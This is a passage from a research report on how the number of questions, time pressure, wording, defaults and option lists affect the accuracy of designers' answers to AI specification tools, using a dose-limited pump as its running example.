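Some users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Kiro similarly lets designers have a language model answer questions for them. A tool that asks too many questions may therefore get no human answers.

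All of these prompts asked people to approve an action, and "yes" was nearly always the right reply. A question about which of the two readings of the pump's "hour" is correct has no such default, so a designer cannot learn that one reply is usually safe unless the system marks a suggested answer that is usually right.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

People can get worse over a day by ignoring warnings, but making decisions may also be tiring in itself. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines *decision fatigue* as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier decisions accumulates. If decision fatigue exists, it would affect even a designer who finds every question worthwhile.

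The best-known evidence concerns Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that mental depletion led judges to reject requests because rejection keeps things as they are.

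Critics doubted that the order of cases was random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) found another way the pattern could arise. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch will avoid starting a case that looks long, and long cases are more often favourable. By Glöckner's figures, 12% of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes of a session, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. He simulated a judge who decided every case correctly and never tired, but postponed any case that would overrun. This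 judge's favourable rulings also fell steeply towards the end of a session.

The simulation assumes that judges can roughly tell how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues dispute. Without that foresight, the decline disappeared from the simulated data. It returned when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis did, and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before. He concludes that the original study overestimated the effect, but does not rule out fatigue. The effect is also suspiciously large, with a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. A replication of a laboratory depletion experiment by 23 labs with 2,142 participants found a difference of 0.04.

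Medical helplines allow a cleaner test, because calls arrive more or less at random. Some earlier studies of decision fatigue in health care reported that staff judged cases more urgent the longer they had worked since a break. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) tested for this shift in about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, then collected data on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish helpline. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, so they could not pick whichever comparison happened to look like fatigue.

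One comparison used the hours when two shifts overlap. Between 1 pm and 5 pm, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for about 0.6 hours and taken 4. Both groups took calls from the same queue. The other comparison was between runs of calls just before and just after a break. If fatigue mattered, tired nurses should have given their usual rating for that type of complaint more often, and rated cases as more urgent to be safe.

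Neither happened, and in all four main tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. The tests used fewer calls than the headline number, roughly 9,600 for the overlapping shifts and 4,900 around breaks, but that was enough to detect an effect half the size of one that members of the team had earlier found among surgeons. In their pilot data, Andersson and colleagues also saw a pattern over the day that looked like decision fatigue. They distrusted it because the mix of patients changes with the time of day, which many earlier studies relied on.

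These results make it unlikely that making decisions, by itself, causes a large and general decline. They do not show whether answers become less accurate, because Andersson and colleagues had urgency ratings but no record of which were correct. Designers who answer formal questions for hours may also tire in a way that nurses taking varied six-minute calls do not.

The load at a given moment seems to matter more than the total so far. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) found that the same emergency physician admitted 28% more patients of the same kind under the heaviest cognitive load than under the lightest. This is closer to overload than to decision fatigue, and it suggests that a designer answering three questions during an emergency could do worse than one answering ten in a quiet hour.

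### Accuracy late in a series

Later events show whether a financial forecast was right. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, one of which analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. This resembles a rising error rate, but haste could explain some of the errors, because analysts may issue many forecasts on days when a lot of news arrives at once.

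A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, described by Ancker and colleagues, avoids that problem. The researchers sent public health messages by email, fax or text and later tested recipients' recall. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling the content by 41%, so a 50% chance of recall would fall to about 37% with one more message per week. The trial measured memory, though, and a designer can answer a specification question without remembering the previous ones.

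Long questionnaires are perhaps the closest everyday parallel, because respondents can lose interest without anything visibly going wrong. Survey researchers therefore watch for late answers that become faster, shorter or more uniform, such as a column of identical ticks. A Kiro user's equivalent would be choosing option A every time, which leaves every requirement as it stands. But a careful designer would also choose A every time if the requirements were fine, and a fast answer may reflect practice. A tool can use these signs to flag answers that may be unreliable, but not to calculate an error rate.

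### A question budget

If the error rate does rise, a tool needs a rule for when to stop asking. In an example with invented numbers, a designer gets the first question wrong 10% of the time, and the error rate rises by two percentage points with each further question. Compared with leaving an ambiguity for someone to resolve later, a right answer gains one unit and a wrong answer loses four, because engineers build on the mistake.

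With an error rate of eₙ on question n, the expected value of asking it is

(1 − eₙ) × 1 − eₙ × 4 = 1 − 5eₙ.

| Question | Error rate | Expected value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 22% | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 24% | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The sixth question adds no net benefit, so the tool should stop after five or six. By the eleventh, the harm from the later questions would cancel out all the earlier gains. Most of the benefit comes from the first three questions, which is a reason to ask about the most serious ambiguities first.

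The budget is very sensitive to the assumptions. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, a question is worth asking only while the error rate is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the first question only breaks even. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, which the designer would reach at question 21. If the error rate rose by one point per question instead of two, the break-even point would move from the sixth question to the eleventh. Spec Kit's limit of five matches the example only by coincidence.

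When the designer isn't asked, the software often guesses, so the number of questions worth asking depends on how accurate its guesses are. Suppose it guesses right 85% of the time, and a wrong guess does as much harm as a wrong answer. Asking then helps only while the designer's error rate is below 15%, which means asking at most three questions. A wrong answer may do more harm than a wrong guess, because colleagues are less likely to revisit something the designer appears to have decided.

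The calculation also considers each question on its own, which suits ambiguities that cause separate problems. If the designer needs every answer to be right, errors compound as they did for Socrates. Assuming independent errors, the chance of getting all six answers right would be 53% at a constant error rate of 10%, but 38% at the rising rates in the table.

### What a real budget would require

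The most important missing number is the error rate at each position in a session. To measure it, researchers need to know what the designer intended before the tool asks each question. They could give participants an intention, as Barnaby and colleagues did, or have designers settle the test cases in advance, with plenty of time and perhaps a colleague to discuss them with. They would also have to randomise the order of the questions. Spec Kit puts high-impact questions first, so early and late questions in its ordinary logs differ in impact as well as position.

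Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Socrates study. It would need about 200 answers at each position to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% on the first question to 20% on the sixth. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% between neighbouring questions would take about 3,800 answers at each position. Fitting a trend across all positions would require fewer answers.

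An average trend could still mislead, because people differ a great deal. Among the physicians Murad and colleagues studied, the middle half responded to between 7% and 72% of depression alerts. If designers vary as much, a limit on questions that suits the average designer would be too high for some and needlessly low for others. The researchers would also need to record how many prompts each designer had handled in the preceding weeks, since that may matter more than a question's position within the session.

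Whether a break restores accuracy matters almost as much as the trend. In the invented example, ten questions in one sitting yield a total of 0.5, while two sittings of five yield 3.0 if the designer recovers fully in between. The parole data suggested complete recovery after a meal, but Andersson and colleagues found no difference between calls before and after a break, so splitting a session might not help.

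The project team has to estimate how much harm an error would do, and this differs between questions. A team might reasonably use its tenth question to ask about a possible overdose and let the software set the exact endpoint of a temperature range.

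## How time pressure changes answers

The error rate depends on how long the designer thinks about each question as well as how many questions came before, but the question budget is based only on the number of questions. A designer in a hurry may spend less time thinking about the first question than a patient designer spends on the tenth.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*. Ratcliff developed it from earlier random-walk models, according to *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*. In this model, a person gathers evidence piece by piece and keeps a running total. Each piece moves the total towards one option or the other, and the person answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The *drift* v is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer.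 The *boundary separation* a is the distance between the boundaries, which is large for a cautious person. The *noise* s measures how much the total fluctuates.

Suppose the pump's designer intends the rolling limit and has to say whether the pump may deliver both doses, at 1:59 and 2:01. Adding up the doses gives evidence for "no", the correct answer, but noticing that they fall in different clock hours gives evidence for "yes". Although most of the evidence favours "no", a few thoughts in a row that favour "yes" can bring the running total of evidence to "yes" before it reaches "no".

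If the total starts midway between the boundaries, the error rate is

1 / (1 + exp(va/s²)).

With va/s² = 3, the designer answers wrongly about 5% of the time. A hurried designer settles for less evidence, so the boundaries are closer together. Halving the distance between them, a, reduces va/s² to 1.5 and raises the error rate to about 18%.

Time pressure cuts average thinking time by about 65%. If a patient answer takes 30 seconds, a hurried one takes 10 or 11. Over five questions, the designer saves less than two minutes, but if errors are independent, the chance that the intended reading remains falls from 78% to 37%.

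These values are illustrative. Researchers originally developed the model for perceptual decisions, and nobody appears to have fitted it to specification questions, which take much longer to read and think through.

### A head start for the suggested answer

Researchers who study the effect of a cue often assume that it moves the starting point. In *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias*, a valid cue shifts the start towards the correct boundary and an invalid cue shifts it away. A suggested answer could work the same way. If z is the distance from the wrong boundary to the starting point, the error rate is

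(exp(−2vz/s²) − exp(−2va/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²)).

This is equivalent to the formula in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016), which uses different notation. With z = a/2, it reduces to the simpler formula above.

Suppose the system wrongly recommends "yes" to the question about 1:59 and 2:01, and the designer therefore starts a quarter of the way from the wrong boundary to the correct one (z = a/4). A correct recommendation would move the starting point to three quarters of the way (z = 3a/4).

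| | Error rate, unhurried | Error rate, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 5% | 18% |
| Wrong suggestion | 22% | 44% |
| Correct suggestion | 1% | 6% |

The 44% figure depends on the head start shrinking in proportion to the boundaries. If the head start stays the same size when the boundaries move to half their original distance, the starting point lies exactly on the wrong boundary. The designer then rubber-stamps the suggestion, accepting it before considering any evidence.

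Relying on a suggestion can still be sensible. In this example, it lowers an unhurried designer's overall error rate if suggestions are right more than about 82% of the time, and a hurried designer's if they are right more than about 68% of the time. At exactly those rates, the head start saves time without changing accuracy. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) derives the general result that an ideal observer's accuracy does not depend on the initial belief. The lower threshold gives a hurried designer more reason to rely on suggestions, although a wrong one also does more damage.

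More time improves answers only if the evidence favors the correct one. A designer who has never considered doses at 1:59 and 2:01 may have no intention to recall, which corresponds to a drift of zero. With the same head start, that designer accepts the suggestion 75% of the time, however far apart the boundaries are.

A suggestion might also change how the designer weighs the evidence. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted the model to choices between an AI and a human informant. The starting point was close to neutral, and people's preferences appeared in the drift, which favoured the AI for knowledge questions and the human for social ones. If a persuasive argument for the clock hour reversed the drift without changing its strength, an unhurried designer starting midway would be wrong 95% of the time and a hurried one 82%. More thinking would then make a wrong answer more likely, as it might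 for someone with a firm misconception about "until".

### Experiments on time pressure and framing

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people more sensitive to wording. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 26 students repeated choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. They described the sure option either as keeping part of a sum or as losing the rest, such as keeping 15 of 60 yuan or losing 45.

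Without a time limit, students chose the gamble 36% of the time when the sure option was worded as a gain and 49% when it was worded as a loss. With a one-second limit, the figures were 11% and 85%. The gap between the two wordings grew from 13 to 74 percentage points.

The second experiment, with 24 students, does not support such a large effect. The wording still affected choices, but the increase in its effect under time pressure was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The two conditions also differed in instructions and feedback. In the unhurried condition, students were told to consider carefully, and after every choice they saw how many points they had earned. In the hurried condition, they had to respond as quickly as possible and got feedback only when they missed the deadline.

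The second experiment also showed one option half a second before the other and varied which came first. Hurried students chose the gamble 54% of the time when it appeared first and 41% when it appeared second. Without a time limit, the order had a small effect in the opposite direction (46% when first, 50% when second). The effect under time pressure could matter for Kiro, whose option A always comes first. But half a second is a large advantage when the limit is one second, and a designer can usually see both of Kiro's options at once.

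Results from other studies vary. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* found that time pressure moved choices towards the sure option for gains and the risky one for losses, as in Gong and colleagues' first experiment. It also cites studies that found the opposite pattern or no effect. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, 40 participants had either four seconds or unlimited time, and the limit did not detectably change the framing effect. Four seconds may not have felt short, since Gong and colleagues' students took 2 to 2.5 seconds on average when they had no limit.

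None of these choices had a correct answer, so the results show how much wording changed people's choices but not how often it caused mistakes. One second is also too short to read a question about the pump, so the nearest equivalent is a designer who skims the question and reacts to a word such as "refuse" or "overdose".

### Experiments on time pressure and AI advice

Studies of AI advice can measure errors directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

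Reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). But wrong advice overturned correct judgments equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That difference is weak evidence because it rests on so few cases. Some of the reversals may also have been ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart.

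In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited how long people could look at faces, not how long they could take to answer. The 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, decided whether they showed the same person, then saw a facial recognition system's verdict and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

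Participants changed their decision in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look. Part of the increase is expected, because first answers were less accurate after the shorter look and so conflicted with the system more often. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. The difference in accuracy loss was not significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, also found no significant effect of time pressure.

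Participants adopted a wrong verdict 33% of the time when they said they were guessing, and 7% of the time when they felt definitely sure. A designer who has barely read the question may accept a suggestion as readily as someone who is guessing.

Software developers are closer to the designers this report is about. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 freelancers to build small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. A language model estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI. By this estimate, the tools saved 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The one-hour group also reused AI output directly in 26% of interactions, compared with 12% in the four-hour group.

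Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly. Padmakumar and colleagues were also testing the new measure, and they judged it partly by whether it showed the expected rise in reliance under time pressure. The study is therefore weaker evidence for that rise than an experiment with an established measure would be.

The timing of the advice can also matter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. When the recommendation came afterwards, time pressure increased overreliance only marginally. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research with the opposite result, in which people were more likely to abandon their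 first decision for the AI's when they had more time. One possible reason is that hurried people may not have time to reconsider their first answer.

Overall, haste probably increases reliance on AI advice in many settings, but the evidence that it makes people accept more *wrong* advice is thin.

### Deadlines and the wish to get back to work

These experiments imposed external time limits, but a designer who gets a question in the middle of other work may want to be rid of it even without a deadline. In the drift-diffusion model, an external deadline can interrupt the designer before the accumulated evidence reaches either boundary, whereas impatience brings the boundaries closer from the start. Removing a deadline gives an interrupted designer time to finish, but an impatient one may still answer in ten seconds.

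Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment has elements of both, since the developers had a fixed time for the whole task but chose which steps to rush. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown, and that this may affect them differently.

Researchers could isolate impatience by giving every designer unlimited time to answer. Half would get the question while a build is paused until they answer, and the other half would get it at a natural break. If the first group made more errors, a tool could improve answers by asking at better moments.

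Impatience is reasonable when little is at stake, but a hurried designer may answer before realising how much harm a mistake could do.

### What response times reveal

A tool can easily record how long each answer took. If an answer arrives sooner than anyone could read the question, the designer did not check it. Otherwise, response time is a weaker guide to correctness than one might expect.

In the basic drift-diffusion model with a neutral start, right and wrong answers take equally long on average. With the head start from the example, an unhurried designer accepts a suggestion in about 40% of the time it takes to reject one, but accepts wrong suggestions as quickly as correct ones. If a designer accepts suggestions faster than they reject them, the suggestions may therefore be influencing their answers, but the difference in time doesn't show which answers are wrong.

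Data from actual choices support using this gap cautiously. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* found that people choosing between items were biased towards a default option in both what they chose and how quickly they chose it. The two biases were only modestly correlated (0.24), so a quick acceptance is weak evidence about any single answer.

Slow answers are also ambiguous. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more correct advice. When the stakes were higher, people took longer yet tended to defer more to wrong advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging X-rays responded more slowly when they believed the advice came from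 an algorithm rather than a human. A designer's long response time may therefore reflect distrust of the source, or just an interruption.

A deadline makes response times less informative. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, people took longer over losses than gains when they had enough time, but the difference disappeared under strong time pressure. If every designer has to answer within ten seconds, it is hard to tell from response times who needed longer and who did not try.

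## How wording, order and the choice of options change answers

Even when designers have plenty of time, their answers depend on the words and options on the screen. Adding or omitting an option can also change their answers without their noticing, though this is not strictly a framing effect because it changes the choice itself.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme. Of the students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the sure option, compared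 with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

Later replications mostly found a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment, the effect was between 53% and 67% of its original size. His own version, given to 1,000 Americans in 2020, produced a gap of about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He had rewritten the story to be about Covid restrictions and had accidentally made it easier to see that both options had the same expected result. Most of the 11 other estimates he collected from 2020 were at least as large as the 36 teams' result, but none matched the original.

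Two experiments adapted the problem to software projects. Graf-Vlachy (2023), in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, asked 124 open-source developers to imagine a project that would finish six weeks late because the team had implemented some requirements incorrectly. Half read that they could drop features and recover two weeks for certain, or simplify the architecture for a one-third chance of recovering all six. The other half read the same options described by the delay that would remain, which was four weeks for certain or a two-thirds chance of six. Leinonen and Denny (2024), in *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit*, gave 853 first-year programming students a similar problem about a course project running six days late.

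| Experiment | Respondents | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 307 students | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
| Graf-Vlachy | 124 developers | 11% | 31% | 20 points |
| Leinonen and Denny | 853 programming students | 50% | 61% | 12 points |

Because each developer was randomly assigned one wording, the 20-point gap implies that roughly 20% or more of developers would have answered differently if they had read the other version. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 34 points.

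Few specification questions offer a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so these percentages don't carry over directly. More often, a question presents a single fact in a good or bad light. For example, a system could tell the pump's designer that under the rolling limit 90 out of 100 patients get every dose they request, or that the pump refuses at least one dose to 10 out of 100. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, review research in which people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Similarly, designers would probably approve the rolling limit more often if they read the first description.

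### Preselected answers

A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. A specification tool creates one if it ticks "nurse doses do not count" in advance and the designer only has to press "continue".

Defaults have large effects in public policy. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they object have much higher effective consent rates than countries where people must sign up, and employees are much more likely to join a retirement plan when enrolment is automatic. The organ donor comparison can mislead because the countries also differ in other ways. Effort explains part of the default effect, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the effect also appears when keeping or changing the default takes equal effort.

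People also keep defaults because they take them as advice. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned which default policymakers had chosen for organ donation. Those told that the default was to be a donor were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. A designer may likewise assume that whoever built the tool had a reason to leave nurse doses out of the limit.

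### Order of the options

Leinonen and Denny also varied which option came first and found no detectable effect. Students chose the gamble 57% of the time when it came first and 55% when it came second (p = 0.55). With 853 students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

This is better evidence about Kiro's fixed option A than is Gong and colleagues' experiment with a one-second limit, because these students could read both options in full before they answered. But they had only two options, and someone given a list of eight interpretations might stop at the first that seems acceptable.

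### Extra options

Adding a third option can change how people choose between the first two. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. In the *attraction effect*, an option becomes more popular when the added one is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other original option.

When the pump's designer chooses between the clock-hour limit and the rolling limit, the rolling limit is the stricter option. Suppose the system adds a third reading, a limit of 5 mg in any 30 minutes. Every pump that meets this limit also meets the rolling limit, so the rolling limit is now the middle option and may look moderate. To produce an attraction effect, the system could instead add a rolling limit whose count resets whenever a nurse changes the syringe. Hardly anyone would want that reading, but it would make the plain rolling limit look well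 thought out.

Psychologists discovered both effects in choices between things like consumer products, and it is not known whether they also occur when designers choose between readings of a specification. They might be weaker there, because a designer who knows what "an hour" was supposed to mean is trying to recognise the option that matches, rather than weighing the merits of each.

People also judge options differently when they see them together than when they see them one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment about two applicants for a job that required an unfamiliar programming language. One had better grades and had written 10 programs in the language, and the other had written 70. Participants who judged a single applicant offered a higher salary to the one with better grades. Participants who saw both offered more to the one with 70 programs, presumably because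 they needed the comparison to see that 10 was not many. A pump designer who is asked to approve 6-minute blocks may have the same difficulty, since nothing on the screen shows what a different method would do.

### Requirements or ideas

The experiments closest to specification work tested the effect of a single word. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, wrote three versions of a list of 25 desiderata (properties that someone wants or needs a system to have) for a health and fitness app. The first version called them ideas and used "might", as in "The system might measure calorie intake". The second called them requirements and replaced "might" with "shall". The third presented them as requirements sorted into five priority levels, based on the opinions of seven colleagues.

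Participants had 60 minutes to design the app on paper. In the first experiment, 42 postgraduates in management and engineering at Lancaster University worked from either ideas or requirements. In the second, 34 postgraduates in information processing science at the University of Oulu worked from either ideas or prioritised requirements. All had at least a year's experience in software development, but none had worked on this kind of app.

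Two judges then graded each design from 1 to 5 for originality and for practicality, without knowing which list the participant had used. A third judge settled disagreements.

| | Mean originality | Mean practicality | Mean importance of the list, as rated by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 | 3.14 |
| Experiment 1, requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 | 4.10 |
| Experiment 2, ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 | 2.29 |
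| Experiment 2, prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.94 |

In both experiments, the designs based on requirements were significantly less original and significantly more practical than those based on ideas. In the first experiment, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas earned a 4 or 5 for originality, compared with 1 of the 21 based on requirements.

Mohanani and colleagues suspect *requirements fixation*, in which designers rely too heavily on anything labelled a "requirement" and stop questioning doubtful, ambiguous or conflicting items. Their data support this only in part. Participants rated the list as more important when it contained requirements, but these ratings explained some of the gain in practicality and hardly any of the loss of originality, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

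The experiments have other limits. The judges for the first one included the paper's first author, who knew the hypothesis. The second changed the label and added priorities at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Graf-Vlachy objects that labelling desiderata "requirements" or "ideas" is not framing in the strict sense, because the labels differ in substance. This seems right, since "shall" marks a feature as mandatory and "might" does not. Participants who departed from a list of ideas were therefore reading it correctly.

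The experiments matter for specification questions mainly because a tool can turn a tentative answer into a firm requirement. Suppose the pump's designer says that nurse doses probably shouldn't count, and the tool writes "The limit shall exclude clinician doses". Later readers, including the designer, will see a firm requirement. Mohanani and colleagues warn that calling a fleeting preference a requirement inflates both its importance and people's confidence in it. The same could happen when the tool asks a question, if it quotes the existing requirement with its "shall" and asks whether to keep it, as in Kiro's option A. Neither experiment tested this, because participants had to design something from the list and nobody asked them what the list meant.

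### How little else has been tested on engineers

For *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) searched for every paper on the subject up to the end of 2016 and found 65, covering 37 biases. Anchoring, the tendency to stick too close to an initial number or idea, appeared in 26 of the papers, and confirmation bias in 23.

| Effect | Papers | Papers about requirements |
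|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3 | 2 |
| Status quo (preferring things as they are) | 3 | 0 |
| Default | 1 | 0 |
| Order (remembering or weighting the first or last item more) | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast (judging an item by what stands next to it) | 1 | 0 |

The count includes papers that only discuss a bias, so the number of experiments is even smaller. According to Graf-Vlachy, the three framing papers either treat framing briefly or use the word in its looser sense. He also cites one study close to specification questions, in which students selected requirements for a project. They took more risks when the descriptions gave each requirement's cost than when they gave its revenue.

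Field research since then has covered more biases but provides little evidence about any one of them. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) summarises a study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who observed developers at work and judged that 953 of 2,084 actions (46%) involved at least one bias. Such observation cannot show what a developer would have done if a question had been worded differently. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving engineers the same specification question and randomly varying the wording, the default or the list of options.

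### When the intended reading is missing

A missing option can do more harm in a specification tool than in a survey. If a transport survey offers only "car" and "bus", a cyclist may tick "bus", but this distorts the published figures only slightly because there are thousands of other answers, and the researchers can add "bicycle" next year. A specification tool has one respondent and uses each answer to discard readings. If no option states the reading the designer intended, every answer leads to a specification the designer didn't want. Later questions cannot repair this because they only choose among the readings that remain.

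Adding "none of the above" is an obvious remedy, and it can work when the options are the readings themselves. If the designer intends Hospira's 6-minute blocks and the tool offers only the clock hour and the rolling hour, choosing "none of the above" shows that the list is incomplete. The tool then has to find the missing reading. Sampling more translations from the same language model may not produce it, and if the designer types it in, the new sentence may also have several readings.

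The designer also has to notice that none of the readings offered fits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intended reading is missing from 10% of questions, designers notice this 60% of the time, and they wrongly choose "none of the above" on 3% of the other questions. Offering "none of the above" then cuts the share of questions where the intended reading is missed without anyone realising from 10% to 4%. About 7 in 10 "none of the above" answers would be justified, so the tool should take them seriously. Nobody appears to have measured the real numbers for specification questions. The 60% may be optimistic, because a rolling limit and 6-minute blocks look so alike.

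When the question is about a concrete case, "none of the above" does not help at all. Suppose the hospital's intention is a fifth reading that the tool never generated. Nurse doses use up the rolling 10 mg allowance, so the pump may have to refuse the patient afterwards, but the pump never refuses a nurse. The tool asks its usual two questions:

1. The patient gets 10 mg at 1:59 and 10 mg at 2:01. The designer correctly answers "forbidden".
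2. The patient gets 6 mg at 1:10 and the nurse gives 6 mg at 1:20. The designer correctly answers "allowed", because the pump never refuses a nurse.

The only reading left is the rolling limit that ignores nurse doses. Under that limit, if a nurse gives 6 mg at 1:10, the patient can still get another 6 mg at 1:20, which the hospital wanted the pump to refuse. The designer made no mistake and had no reason to choose "none of the above", because a pump either is or is not allowed to deliver a dose.

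If the second question had put the nurse's dose first, the designer would have correctly answered "forbidden". The tool would then have kept the rolling limit that counts nurse doses, and the pump would have refused a nurse whose patient had recently used up the allowance.

These questions meet the coverage condition from Socrates, but the list of readings is incomplete. The tool could discover this only by asking about a case on which all the remaining readings agree, and the loop never asks about such a case because the answer could not narrow the list. Kiro's questions about surprising sample behaviours might catch the error if they happened to include a dose that follows a nurse's.

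### Did the designer have an intention?

In the fifth-reading example the designer knew exactly what the hospital wanted, but designers often know less. Suppose a designer would answer "no" to both "Should the pump allow 20 mg within two minutes?" and "Should the pump refuse a patient in pain at 2:01?". These answers conflict, because the first forbids the second dose and the other allows it.

The designer's answer may have been a *misreported intention*, meaning that the hospital wanted the rolling limit all along and the mention of pain led the designer to give an answer that didn't match. It may instead have been a *newly formed intention*, meaning that nobody had ever thought about doses on either side of two o'clock, so the designer decided on the spot, using whatever the question brought to their attention.

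Decision researchers have long debated whether people already have preferences or construct them when asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes the view that people often construct them. Part of the evidence is that equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph apply this view to software and argue that an analyst and a user create short-lived preferences together during an interview, although much of their field assumes that the user's requirements already exist. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that the constructed view may have gone too far, and that lasting preferences are common and strongly influence choices.

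Both accounts can be true of the same designer. Someone who has seen an overdose probably has a firm view about 20 mg in two minutes but may have no view about whether a nurse's dose counts.

If the intention already existed, one answer is correct, and framing experiments can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. Anyone whose answer to a two-option question changes with the wording must be wrong under one of the two wordings. The error rate, averaged over both wordings, is therefore at least half the gap between them. That is at least 10% for Graf-Vlachy's developers, whose gap was 20 points, and at least about 6% for Leinonen and Denny's students. These figures are only illustrative, because people choosing between a sure recovery of two weeks and a gamble on six may not have had a settled preference either.

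If the designer forms the intention while answering, there was no earlier intention for the answer to match, so the error rate is undefined. Some answers are still better than others. The hospital set a limit to prevent overdoses, which is a strong reason not to allow 20 mg in two minutes, even if nobody had considered the case. Sometimes the purpose doesn't settle the question. Preventing overdoses is a reason to count the nurse's dose, but trusting the nurse's judgment is a reason not to, and the wording of the question may then determine the answer.

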